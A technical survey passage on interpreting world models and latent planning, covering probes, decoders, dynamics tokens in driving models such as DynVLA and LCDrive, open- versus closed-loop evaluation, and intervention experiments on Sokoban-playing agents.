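$$\bar X_i = \mu_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \delta_{i,t}$$

Errors of +0.2, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.1 average to zero. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps of rollout gave much smaller errors than single estimates, apparently because the network overestimated some positions and underestimated others. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors mostly had the same sign. A shared error can still be harmless, since overrating every move by 0.2 doesn't change which move ranks highest.

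The claim that search corrects the model's errors needs two qualifications. First, Guei and colleagues measured the averages along games that MuZero had played, whereas a search most often revisits moves with high estimated values, including overestimated ones. Errors in the visited part of a tree may therefore cancel less well. Second, their mathematical argument assumes that the average error shrinks, which they inferred from their plots.

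The results for large searches fit this more cautious reading. More simulations made the Go and Gomoku programs stronger, but Breakout and Ms. Pacman scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suggest that a very large tree extends so far ahead that accumulated errors outweigh the benefit of searching further. A planner that is safe with a small search may therefore get worse on a faster computer that runs more simulations, and testing it at one search size does not show that it is safe at another.

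### What a decoded picture leaves uncertain

A jointly trained decoder changes the states it reads. At each training step, the encoder's weights move to reduce the sum of MuZero's usual loss and the weighted decoder loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{decoder}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}}$$

de Vries and colleagues added a decoder precisely because it has this effect. The pictures in the later study thus show what MuZero represents when engineers reward it for being drawable. An ordinary MuZero may discard more. Equal playing strength does not rule this out, since latent states can differ completely and still lead to the same moves. Training a decoder on a frozen network avoids the problem, and is the better choice for an investigator who has to examine a system as it was deployed.

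Objects missing from the decoded pictures are equally hard to interpret. MuZero scored about 359 in Breakout, which requires returning the ball many times. All its information about the screen passed through the latent state, so the state must have contained at least enough about the ball to position the paddle. The decoder probably left the ball out because, like the distant ladder, it covers too few pixels to affect the penalty much. When Guei and colleagues retrained the Breakout program with different decoder weights, the pictures were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. The scores stayed between 331 and 384 throughout, so picture quality was a poor guide to how well the program played.

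A decoder can also add details that the latent state does not contain. With a squared-error penalty, the best picture for a given latent state is the average of all the training images that produce that state. If the ball is equally likely to be in two places, the average shows two faint balls, which accurately reflects the uncertainty. But if the encoder ignores roof ladders and only one van in a hundred carries one, the average is a crisp picture of a bare roof. An inspector would conclude that the system had checked the roof for a ladder, even though the latent state contained no information about one. Decoders that generate realistic images are more dangerous because they replace the two faint balls with one sharp ball, possibly in the wrong place.

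An inspector can catch invented detail by editing the input, for example by adding a ladder to a roof in the camera image, and decoding the new latent state. If the roof is still bare in the decoded picture, that part of the picture came from the decoder's training data. The same check applies to decoders for dynamics tokens in driving models.

### What a probe's score means

Probes avoid some of these problems because they target one quantity and give a measurable error. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models that simulate Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame with a diffusion model. The true positions of the ball and paddle came from the game's memory.

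In Breakout, a linear probe on IRIS predicted the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85 and its vertical position with an $R^2$ of 0.58. For the paddle and the score, $R^2$ was above 0.99, but a linear probe on the raw pixels did just as well on those two. Information that is easy to read from an image is usually also easy to read from a network that has processed the image, so the paddle and score results are weak evidence about what the network learned.

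The ball is a more informative test, because the probes failed on raw pixels and on an untrained network. But a probe on IRIS's encoder alone reached 0.83, and the transformer that predicts the future added only 0.02. A high score on the current frame is evidence about perception, and prediction has to be tested separately.

**A probe may fail only because it is too weak.** In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a small nonlinear network scored 0.91 on the same states. A linear probe on the raw pixels scored −1.31 even though the ball is visible on the screen, so a low linear score does not show that the information is missing.

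The more powerful a probe is, the more likely it is to compute the answer itself from partial information in the hidden states, or to memorise it. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this in language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined the probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

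For the car, engineers could assign each street in the recordings a random number, shared by all frames from that street, and train a probe to predict it. Suppose the probe scores 0.90 on pedestrian distance and 0.85 on the random numbers when tested on new frames from the same streets. It can evidently identify streets and look up memorised answers, so it might have predicted the distance from where people usually cross. Scores of 0.90 and 0.10 would be much stronger evidence that the hidden states encode pedestrian distance.

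Shuffling the labels frame by frame is a weaker check. No probe can predict such labels on new frames, however much it memorises, so a bad score shows only that the test is not leaking answers. Zhang used this kind of control. Zhang's "selectivity gap" is a separate measure, the difference between the scores of a nonlinear and a linear probe, which measures how simply the network stores a quantity.

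**Information can be present without affecting the action.** A car's latent state might contain the colour of every parked vehicle because colour helped the encoder with something else. A probe could then detect colour even if the planner never used it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found a similar gap in two reward models, which score a language model's answers. He split each score into contributions from parts of the network, then intervened on those parts to measure their effects. The average rank correlation between the contributions and the measured effects was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. Splitting up a score differs from probing, but both methods observe the network without intervening on it.

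Zhang did test whether IRIS uses the information that the probes decoded, by pushing its internal states along the directions the probes had found. The further he pushed, the more the predicted codes changed, with correlations of 0.96 or more. This is weak evidence of use, because a large enough push in almost any direction would disturb a network's predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. He also measured only how much the predictions changed, and did not check whether the predicted ball moved the way the push implied. Experiments on agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, described later, come closer to checking this.

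### Probing newer world models for physical quantities

Motion is harder to decode than position, and it matters more for safety because avoiding a pedestrian requires estimating how fast they are moving. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed three recent models on simulated tasks with a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing images. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards and its own latent predictions, without reconstruction. LeWM, introduced in *LeWorldModel* (2026), is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict the latent states of future observations without using image targets or rewards.

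They measured each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control network with shuffled training targets, so 100% means the latent state did not help the probe. They split the data by whole episodes so that nearly identical neighbouring frames would not appear in both training and test data. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7%. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22% and were consistently larger in models that learned from images than in models that received the true physical state. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM saw a single frame instead of three, their velocity errors rose to about 130%, as one would expect, since a still image does not show motion.

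The second part of the study tested the rollouts using *latent rollout consistency*, the $R^2$ between the predicted and encoded latent states for the same time step. Consistency was very low for the image-based versions of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, even a few steps ahead, although both controllers solved their tasks. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may compensate for a poor dynamics model. If so, reading the rollout would reveal little about why the controller chose an action.

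Probes can miss errors in a planner's predictions because they read the current state, while those errors affect only future states. In an experiment without a learned model, the researchers had a planner balance the pole using the exact simulator, then added random noise to the simulator's predictions. The reward fell as the noise grew, but the probes still scored a perfect 1. When the researchers kept the dynamics exact and added noise to the encoder instead, rollout consistency collapsed while the reward often stayed high. Probe scores and rollout consistency therefore cannot replace each other, and a low consistency score does not by itself mean that a planner will fail.

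A small probe error doesn't guarantee that the model will succeed at the task either. In a version of the cart task where LeWM received a scrambled but complete copy of the physical state, it succeeded with a position error of about 0.5% and failed with one just above 1.5%. The image-based version failed with an error slightly over 1%, which someone who saw no other result would probably have accepted. Other errors, including those in velocity, may have contributed to the failures, so these figures are not thresholds.

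Good rollouts did not always lead to high reward. Given a single frame and the true velocities, LeWM had 94.4% consistency over 30 steps but earned a reward of only 195, compared with 757 for the version that received the complete state. Swinging the pole upright takes longer than 30 steps.

The three tasks are simple and deterministic, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that success implies an accurate model. They also define an accurate model strictly, requiring the latent state to preserve everything about the environment. A MuZero-style model may fail that requirement and still contain everything its task needs.

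One detail of their method points to a partial solution. To plan with LeWM, they read each predicted state with a probe and calculated the cost from the readings, which earned more reward than comparing latent states directly. Because the readings determine the predicted cost in such a planner, an inspector knows that the probed quantities affect the choice, although the readings can still be wrong.

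### A shared toolkit for inspecting world models

Comparing such studies is difficult because researchers usually write new probing code for each model. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey et al., 2026) introduced WorldModelLens, an open-source toolkit intended to fix this. A developer connects a world model by supplying four functions, which encode an observation, advance the latent state, create a starting state and, if needed, draw a random sample. The developer also declares which optional parts the model has, such as a decoder or a reward predictor. The same analysis code can then run on every connected model.

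The toolkit records internal states by name and time step, and can replay a rollout with some of them overwritten. Its probes come with permutation tests, which shuffle the labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a score as good as the real one. This guards against lucky results, but a probe can still get a significant score by memorising, or by decoding information that the planner does not use.

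The only full demonstration so far uses I-JEPA, a model that predicts hidden parts of an image. Challagundla and colleagues compared the image patches the network attended to most with those that most influenced its prediction, according to a gradient-based estimate. In three of four layers, the agreement was indistinguishable from zero, so an attention heat map, a popular way to show which parts of an image a network uses, would have been misleading.

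Mounting the toolkit without recording anything raised the time per step from 202.5 to 227.4 milliseconds. Recording every internal state took 1,360 milliseconds per step, during which a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 13.6 metres. Continuous recording in a moving vehicle would therefore have to be selective. These timings are provisional, and the software is at an early stage. Some of its connected models are re-implementations that do not load the published weights, so results from probing them may not apply to the original models.

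### What disappears when predictions become text

Text would be the most convenient form for reading a model's predictions, but it can lose most of their content. *Imagine, Don't Narrate* (Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama) introduces LID-Bench, a simulated test of conversations in which the true hidden states, such as a person's trust and resistance, are known at every turn. Nobody could measure these states in a real conversation, so predictions about them couldn't be checked.

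Three text-generating models with 117 to 350 million parameters all learned how the hidden states change, but when they wrote out their predictions, 89 to 100% of that signal was lost by the fifth step. The researchers' own model, Social-JEPA, predicts latent states without writing anything. It forecast the hidden states 2.8 to 3.9 times more accurately and ran more than 1,000 times faster.

According to MIT Media Lab's project page, *Interaction World Models*, generative models write the other person's next reply and then analyse it. A person may say "okay" whether or not their trust has dropped slightly, and the next prediction starts from that "okay", so information about the drop is lost. A model trained to describe its predicted state directly, for example by giving a number for trust, might lose far less. The project page also reports that tripling the number of parameters did not close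 the gap, but all the models tested were tiny by current standards, so the figures may not hold for large ones.

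## Driving models that reason in dynamics tokens

Some driving models generate learned codes, called dynamics tokens, before acting. An investigator can study this short sequence of symbols instead of hundreds of thousands of numbers, but has no dictionary for them. Training determines what each code stands for, and the names designers give to groups of codes reflect only what the designers intended.

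### How DynVLA makes its tokens

Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *DynVLA*, created their codes before training the model that drives. They first trained a separate network, the tokenizer, to describe what changes between two front-camera images taken one second apart:

1. The tokenizer cuts both images into patches and passes them through a transformer together with eight *queries*, which are learned vectors that gather information from the patches. Four queries are for changes caused by the car's own motion (the ego queries) and four are for everything else that moves (the environment queries).
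2. Each query yields a vector of 32 numbers. The tokenizer replaces it with the closest entry in a codebook, a learned list of 64 vectors. The ego and environment queries have separate codebooks, and the chosen entry is the token.
3. One decoder receives the first image and the eight chosen entries, and has to produce the second image.
4. Another decoder receives a bird's-eye map of the first moment and the same eight entries, and has to produce the map of the second moment.
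5. A small network receives only the four ego entries and has to predict how the car moved between the two images.

Training minimises the sum of the errors:

$$L = L_{\text{image}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{map}} + L_{\text{codebook}} + L_{\text{ego}}$$

The codebook term keeps the vectors close to the entries that replace them, and $L_{\text{ego}}$ is the squared error of the predicted car motion. Choosing one of 64 entries takes 6 bits, so eight tokens hold at most 48 bits about one second of traffic. The decoder can produce a detailed picture from so few bits because it also receives the first image.

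The tokenizer needs the second image, which does not exist yet when the car has to plan its path. Shang and colleagues therefore ran the tokenizer on recorded drives and trained the driving model to predict the resulting tokens from the current image, the image from a second earlier, an instruction and the car's own state, all of which are available while driving. The model first generates 16 tokens for the next two seconds, then the path. For the car passing the van, the ego tokens might represent braking and the environment tokens a pedestrian entering the lane.

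### Why the codes collapse without the ego/environment split

A tokenizer trained only to reproduce images and maps can use very few of its codes, a problem called codebook collapse. Most of a street looks the same one second later, so the decoder can copy buildings and parked cars from the first image. Ignoring the codes then adds little reconstruction error, and many different movements end up sharing the same few codes.

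Shang and colleagues observed it when they removed both the separate queries and the penalty on predicted car motion. With both in place, the number of codes in use rose quickly. The penalty forces the ego codes to distinguish braking from accelerating, because the small network that predicts the car's motion has no image input. But the experiment removed both together, so it does not show how much each contributes.

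The split also helps distinguish the car's own motion from changes around it. If the vehicle ahead gets closer, the car may be moving forward or the other vehicle may be reversing, and a single set of codes could confuse the two. The car's measured motion determines what the ego codes mean, leaving the environment codes to represent the remaining changes. The environment codes have no comparable measurement and depend only on the image and map decoders, so there is less reason to expect a separate code for a pedestrian's movement than for the car's braking.

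### What the tokens add to the planning score

NAVSIM is a benchmark made from recorded city driving. A model sees a scene and plans a path, which the benchmark scores with the PDM Score (PDMS):

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for causing no collision, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $EP$ for progress along the route, $TTC$ for keeping a safe time margin before any collision, and $C$ for comfort. Each term lies between 0 and 1. Papers report the average score over all scenes as a percentage, and human drivers score 94.8. A plan that hits the pedestrian has $NC = 0$ and scores zero, however smooth it is.

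Shang and colleagues trained versions of the same model that differed in what they generated before the path:

| Generated before the path | PDMS | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 0.20 |
| Description of the scene | 85.3 | 3.04 |
| Named manoeuvre | 86.0 | 0.43 |
| Future image | 86.3 | 2.29 |
| Optical flow (the movement of each pixel) | 86.4 | 2.29 |
| Dynamics tokens | 87.2 | 0.37 |

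The difference in time matters as much as the difference in score. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 3.7 metres in 0.37 seconds and could still stop two metres short of the pedestrian. In 2.29 seconds it covers 22.9 metres and would already have hit her. These times come from a data-centre GPU, so a car's own computer may be slower.

The 1.6-point gain came mostly from staying on the road. The drivable-area score rose from 93.8 to 95.3, while the no-collision score rose only from 98.3 to 98.6. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for high PDMS, then widened the gap to 3 points, with scores of 91.7 with tokens and 88.7 without. The no-collision score was 98.6 in both cases, and the whole advantage came from better progress and fewer departures from the drivable area. The no-collision score had little room to improve, but these figures only weakly support the idea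 that predicting other road users makes the model hit fewer of them.

The gain itself looks real, since it also appeared when Shang and colleagues started from a different pretrained model. With that model, the score rose from 85.3 to 86.6 before reinforcement learning and from 88.4 to 91.0 after it. More tokens did not always help. Predicting four seconds ahead gave 86.6, and using 16 tokens per second instead of eight gave 86.5. Shang and colleagues suggest that predictions further ahead are too uncertain to be useful and that extra tokens are redundant.

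The improvement depended partly on what the tokens had learned to encode. Generating anything before the path gives a network more computation, which might also help, but scene descriptions and future images took far more computation and helped less. Tokens from the version without the ego/environment split also raised the score only to 85.8.

Training with dynamics tokens could improve the planned path in two ways. The model may use the tokens when it plans, or learning to predict them may have taught the network to notice motion in camera images, which would improve the path even if the network ignored the tokens while planning. Either could produce a higher score, so the score shows that training with tokens helps but not whether the model's reasoning is action-faithful.

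### Moving tokens from one scene to another

To show what the tokens mean, Shang and colleagues extracted them from one scene and decoded them with the current image and map of another. In the paper's examples, the ego tokens transferred the first car's motion to the new scene, and the environment tokens controlled how the surrounding vehicles moved. This is better evidence than a decoded picture of the original scene, because the decoder could not have copied the transferred motion from the new scene's image. However, the examples are selected pictures, so they don't show how often the transfer fails.

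The demonstration also tests only the tokenizer's decoder. The driving model treats each token as a vocabulary item and learns its own internal vector for it, which need not represent what the decoder draws from that token. A token that the decoder draws as a pedestrian stepping into the road might act in the driving model as a general signal to slow down, or have no effect. The model also has direct access to the camera images and the car's speed when it generates the path, so it could produce the same action without using the token. To find out whether the path depends on a token, researchers must change that token inside the driving model and measure whether the path changes.

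Training ties the ego tokens to the car's own motion, so when the model generates them, it in effect drafts its next two seconds of driving before it generates the path. Agreement between the draft and the path would therefore be unsurprising, and would not show that the pedestrian tokens affected the path.

The paper's failure cases have the same ambiguity. In two of them, the model wrongly predicted that the vehicle ahead would keep going and planned to follow it straight. The false prediction may have caused the bad plan, or the network may have misread the images and derived both from the same mistake.

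### How LCDrive alternates proposals with predictions

DynVLA predicts one future and then acts, so its tokens contain no comparison between braking and holding speed. Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced LCDrive, which considers two possible courses of action. For each, it generates a chain that alternates between proposed actions $A$ and predicted world states $W$:

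$$A_0,\; W_1,\; A_1,\; W_2,\; \dots,\; A_4,\; W_5$$

Each $A$ covers one second and has ten tokens, one per tenth of a second, from the same list of 1,024 small movements that the model uses for its final path. Each $W$ has two vectors summarising up to 64 nearby road users during that second, as seen from where the proposal would have taken the car. After two chains of five seconds each, the model generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. For the car by the van, one chain might propose holding speed and predict a pedestrian directly ahead, while the other proposes braking and predicts her crossing safely in front.

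The network takes in both chains and generates a path, which may match neither. No separate cost function chooses between the chains. An investigator can plot the proposed actions on a map, but the world states are ordinary latent vectors that can't be plotted this way.

To create training examples, Tan and colleagues sampled proposals from a frozen model that did not reason. They calculated where each proposal would have taken the car, converted the recorded positions of other road users to that viewpoint, and encoded the result as the correct $W$. The recorded traffic stays the same, so if a cyclist would have braked when the car swerved, the training example still shows the cyclist riding on. LCDrive therefore learns how recorded traffic would look from a different position, but not how people respond to the car.

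The last training stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward for staying close to the human driver's path. Tan and colleagues call this closed-loop, but the reward only compares a planned path with a recorded one.

### How LCDrive compares with text reasoning

Tan and colleagues tested LCDrive on 23,758 recorded clips. Lower is better on every row:

| Measure | No reasoning | Text reasoning | LCDrive |
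|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human path (m) | 1.762 | 1.650 | 1.626 |
| Average distance between corners of planned and recorded car (m) | 0.986 | 0.642 | 0.880 |
| Off the road within 2.5 seconds (%) | 1.753 | 1.391 | 1.219 |
| Off the road within 5 seconds (%) | 5.279 | 3.005 | 3.292 |
| Collision within 2.5 seconds (%) | 0.348 | 0.276 | 0.289 |
| Collision within 5 seconds (%) | 2.207 | 0.905 | 0.836 |

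LCDrive did better than the model without reasoning on every measure, but part of that advantage came with reinforcement learning, which the other model did not receive. Before that stage, LCDrive's average distance from the human path was 1.668 metres and its collision rate within five seconds was 1.591%. Both figures were already better than those of the model without reasoning, so the latent chains helped on their own, but more than half of the drop in collisions came with reinforcement learning.

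LCDrive and the text-reasoning model perform about equally, each ahead on three of the six measures. This is a respectable result for LCDrive, because the text model had trained on more than 100 times as much driving data. That difference in training data also means the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning in latent states instead of words.

The paper's table shows a lower average distance for the text model than for LCDrive in nine of fifteen scenario types, although the paper states that LCDrive's was lower in all of them. The text model did better when another vehicle cut in (1.884 metres against LCDrive's 2.385) and when pedestrians or cyclists were involved (1.655 against 1.707). It also did better when following a lead vehicle (1.455 against 1.708), which the paper lists as one of LCDrive's largest advantages. LCDrive's overall lead comes from general driving, which makes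 up 30% of the clips and where its distance was 1.166 metres against the text model's 1.434. Averaged over the other fourteen scenario types, both models' distance is 1.78 metres.

The claim of faster inference also needs a qualification. Two chains of five steps contain 120 tokens, while the text model's reasoning averaged about 72. Chains of 24 or 48 tokens would take less compute than text, but Tan and colleagues tested those only with true world states.

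**The pictures of LCDrive's reasoning do not show its predictions.** Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily turn a latent token back into something a person can read. For their figure of example scenes, they gave a version of the model the true world states and drew those states. The vehicles are therefore in the right places by construction, and a picture made this way would show a pedestrian even if LCDrive had failed to predict one.

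Tan and colleagues also measured how closely the final path followed the proposals, again with true world states. After reinforcement learning, the final path was on average 0.581 metres from the nearer of the two proposals, while the proposals were on average 0.961 metres from the human path. They conclude that the model relies on its proposals and refines them. But one network generated both the proposals and the path from the same images, so they would probably be similar even if the proposals had no effect on the path. The comparison is also uneven, because the first figure is the distance to the nearer proposal and the second is an average over both.

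### Adding decoders to latent tokens

OneVL, the driving model with six latent positions, comes with a way to read them. Four of the positions are visual and two are for language. *Xiaomi OneVL* (2026) describes training the model with both a language decoder and a visual world-model decoder. The developers suggest that earlier latent methods did worse than written reasoning because they compressed only language, which is already an abstraction of the scene. Xiaomi claims on its project page, *OneVL*, that the model is the first latent method to beat written reasoning, and that it runs as fast as a model that outputs only the answer. On NAVSIM, it beat written reasoning by about half a point.

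A language decoder produces text that a passenger can read, but like an image decoder, it may add plausible content that the latent positions do not contain.

Other designs assign each group of tokens a type of knowledge. The model in *Think Densely, Act Sparsely* (2026) has compact groups for visual, semantic and geometric knowledge. These labels describe the training targets. Tang and colleagues point out that, without probing or intervention, it is unclear whether such tokens encode risk, intention and motion or merely statistical shortcuts.

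### Why open-loop scores do not settle closed-loop safety

Most of the results above come from open-loop tests, in which the model's plan never changes its later inputs. *VLG-Drive* (2026) describes NAVSIM's standard test as a four-second, non-reactive protocol, so the other road users follow the recording whatever the car does.

If a model's plans drift 20 centimetres to the right every half-second, an open-loop test that starts each new plan from the human driver's position would record only small errors. On a real road, each plan would start where the last one ended, so after five seconds the car would be two metres off course and the model would be receiving views that were rare in its training data. An open-loop score also doesn't measure delay, because the recorded scene is paused until the model finishes.

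Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, cite a finding from the driving model Think2Drive that models with similar open-loop errors can have success rates anywhere from 20% to 100% in interactive simulation. They propose measuring the mismatch with a Closed-loop Safety Gap:

$$\text{CSG} = F_{OL} - S_{CL}, \qquad S_{CL} = 1 - \frac{\text{collision rate}}{\text{route complexity}}$$

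$F_{OL}$ is an open-loop score rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $S_{CL}$ is a closed-loop safety score. If a model has an open-loop score of 0.92 and collides on 30% of routes with a complexity of 1, its safety score is 0.70 and the gap is 0.22. A large positive gap means good predictions are not leading to safe driving.

The metric has two weaknesses. Zeng and Dong do not specify how to calculate route complexity, and the gap depends heavily on it. With a complexity of 2, the same model's gap would shrink to 0.07. A small gap also doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a model that scores 0.4 on both parts has a gap of zero. *A Latent-Centric Perspective on World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, Dong and Shao, 2026) presents the gap as a diagnostic, which makes more sense than using it as a safety rating.

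NavHard, a newer NAVSIM test, partly approximates closed-loop testing. According to *VLG-Drive*, it first scores a plan from a recorded scene. It then scores further plans from artificial starting points around where the human driver was four seconds later, giving more weight to plans that start near the end of the model's first plan. The final score is the product of the scores from the two stages.

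*SparseWAM* (2026) reports that a driving model called DriveFine scored 89.7 on the ordinary version of the newer benchmark and 30.5 on NavHard. Its no-collision score fell from 97.6 in the first stage to 82.1 in the second, and its drivable-area score fell from 90.0 to 71.3. Harder scenes, artificial images and the multiplication all lower the final score, so accumulated driving errors cannot account for the whole drop.

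The drop can be just as large in full closed-loop simulation. On NAVSIM's second version, *Latent-WAM* (2026) reports the highest score among the methods it compares. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator in which the car's actions determine what it sees next, the same model completed 84.2% of the road on the easiest level but only 45.9% overall, which was still the best result in the comparison. The model was not trained in HUGSIM, which probably explains some of the difference.

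Shang and colleagues also tested DynVLA in closed loop on Bench2Drive, an interactive benchmark. The model successfully completed 72.73% of its routes, compared with 67.27% for the best earlier models without privileged information. This is good evidence about the complete system, but they report no matching run without dynamics tokens, so it is unclear how much the tokens contributed.

Closed-loop simulation also has to match real driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a test of six versions of a driving model in a learned simulator and in real vehicles. The rankings agreed for hazardous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The correlations are presumably negative because versions with higher simulator scores had fewer incidents on the road. With only six versions, a correlation of −0.84 is compatible with a true relationship anywhere between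 almost none and nearly perfect.

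## Experiments that change the internal plan

Researchers can test whether a model uses the future it predicts by changing the prediction inside the model and measuring the effect on its action. Tang and colleagues consider this question key for driving models that predict future scenes, but the best evidence so far comes from puzzle and chess programs.

### What makes an intervention a fair test

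Suppose the car by the van brakes, and its engineers believe it does so because its latent state places a pedestrian in the lane. They use a probe to find a direction $w$ along which the decoded pedestrian moves back towards the pavement, and they push the latent state that way:

$$z' = z + \alpha w$$

$\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. If the engineers are right, the car should now hold its speed. Swerving into the oncoming lane would also be a reaction to the edit, but the car has no reason to swerve if its lane is empty.

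The engineers also need an edit that should make no difference, such as an equally large push along the direction for the van's colour or along a random direction. If the car stops braking after that push too, it is reacting to any disturbance, and the first result is little evidence that it uses the pedestrian in its plan. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) quantifies this comparison, although it edits a driving model's inputs rather than its latent states. It defines the *faithfulness displacement* $F$ as the change in the planned path due to the pedestrian, and the *interference displacement* $I$ as the change when the researchers darken the camera images to look like night. A model that uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting has an $F$ much larger than its $I$. Choosing an irrelevant edit takes judgement, since a careful driver might slow down at night.

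The edited state must also be one the model could plausibly have produced. If $\alpha$ is so large that the decoded pedestrian is 50 metres inside a building, training has not prepared the planner for that state, and its response is poor evidence about normal driving. Copying a latent state from a real scene with an empty lane avoids extreme values. The combination of copied state and camera input can still be unnatural, because the cameras still show a pedestrian that the copied state omits.

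An implausible edit weakens some conclusions more than others. If researchers replace a prediction with noise and the car drives exactly as before, it was probably not relying on the prediction, though it might have learned to fall back on its cameras when a prediction looks wrong. If the car drives badly, the prediction may have mattered, or the noise may simply have disrupted the network.

Changing the prediction alone may also have no effect even when the path normally depends on it, because the cameras can supply the same information by a second route. Researchers have to block that route to find out whether the path depends on the prediction.

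The editing procedure can itself alter the model's behavior. *VLADriveBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing written reasoning in driving models, checks for this with a *self-splice*, which reinserts the model's own reasoning unedited. If the path changes after a self-splice, the procedure caused the change.

### Steering an agent that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8x8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

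In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a DRC agent, a type that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Unlike MuZero, it has no separately trained dynamics model and no search procedure. It learned from rewards which moves to make, and its training did not require it to predict their results. Its hidden state is also an 8x8 grid, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, and the network updates it three times before every move.

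For each square, the researchers looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". Linear probes given only the 32 numbers for a square predicted both far better than probes given the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the agent evidently stores its plan for a square at that square.

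The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, formed mostly connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded routes matched its later behaviour increasingly well as it waited. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that such an agent also gives itself extra time by pacing in circles at the start of a level. Its internal plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead.

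To test whether the agent follows the plan the probes decode, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and a direction vector to a single square to steer the agent or a box onto the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random vectors of similar length.

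| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plan controls the behaviour. The edit marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest, and in the published examples the decoded plan changed to match. A network disrupted by an implausible state would also probably not have played well enough to solve the level.

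The comparison with random vectors was necessary because some of them also worked on the agent's own route. The success rates of the five random sets varied so widely that at least one set in every layer must have worked in more than half the levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can drive the agent off it. The clearest contrast with random vectors is for boxes in the third layer, at 80.6% against 4.1%. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 handmade ones, so the tests were less varied than 200 separately designed levels would be.

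### How the agent extends and abandons paths

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a DRC agent constructs its plan. They needed no probes, because many of the 96 channels (grids of numbers, one number per square) could be interpreted directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from that square. They identified 59 of these *path channels*.

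The network begins by marking squares next to the boxes and the targets. At each update, its learned weights extend every marked path by about one square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two ends meet. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it cannot go straight. If two paths compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

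Walls produce negative values. When a path hits a wall, the negative value travels back along the path and erases its last few squares, which lets an alternative grow. In one level, a path growing from the target went straight at a junction, turned at a wall and hit another. The erasure then weakened the path at the junction, and the agent found the correct branch.

The researchers tested this account by forcing the negative values at the second wall to be positive. The agent no longer backtracked and drew a path straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same edit prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases in channels for moves more than about ten steps away, but in only 48.9% in channels for nearer moves. They attribute the lower figure to other effects of negative values in those channels, such as suppressing competing paths.

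They also erased what the path channels carried over from one step to the next. Setting a channel to zero could have put the network into a state it had never encountered, so they had the network recompute the channel from the current board instead. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

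In another test, they edited channels on 10,000 moves to make the agent take a different action:

| Edited part of the network | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold only the next move | 98.9–99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using a probe's direction | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using a probe's direction | 20.7% |

The highest scores are the least informative about planning. The next-move channels directly feed the part of the network that picks the action, so it is unsurprising that editing them changes the action. The score for agent movement is low partly because its channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. The probes scored lower than the channels because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

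Editing the agent's hidden state showed that the agent favours the route that connects to the target first, rather than the shortest one. The researchers placed two unfinished routes in the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from the target. The agent chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares from the target instead, the agent chose the shorter one. In ordinary play, the first route to connect is usually also the shortest, so watching the agent play would hardly have revealed this preference.

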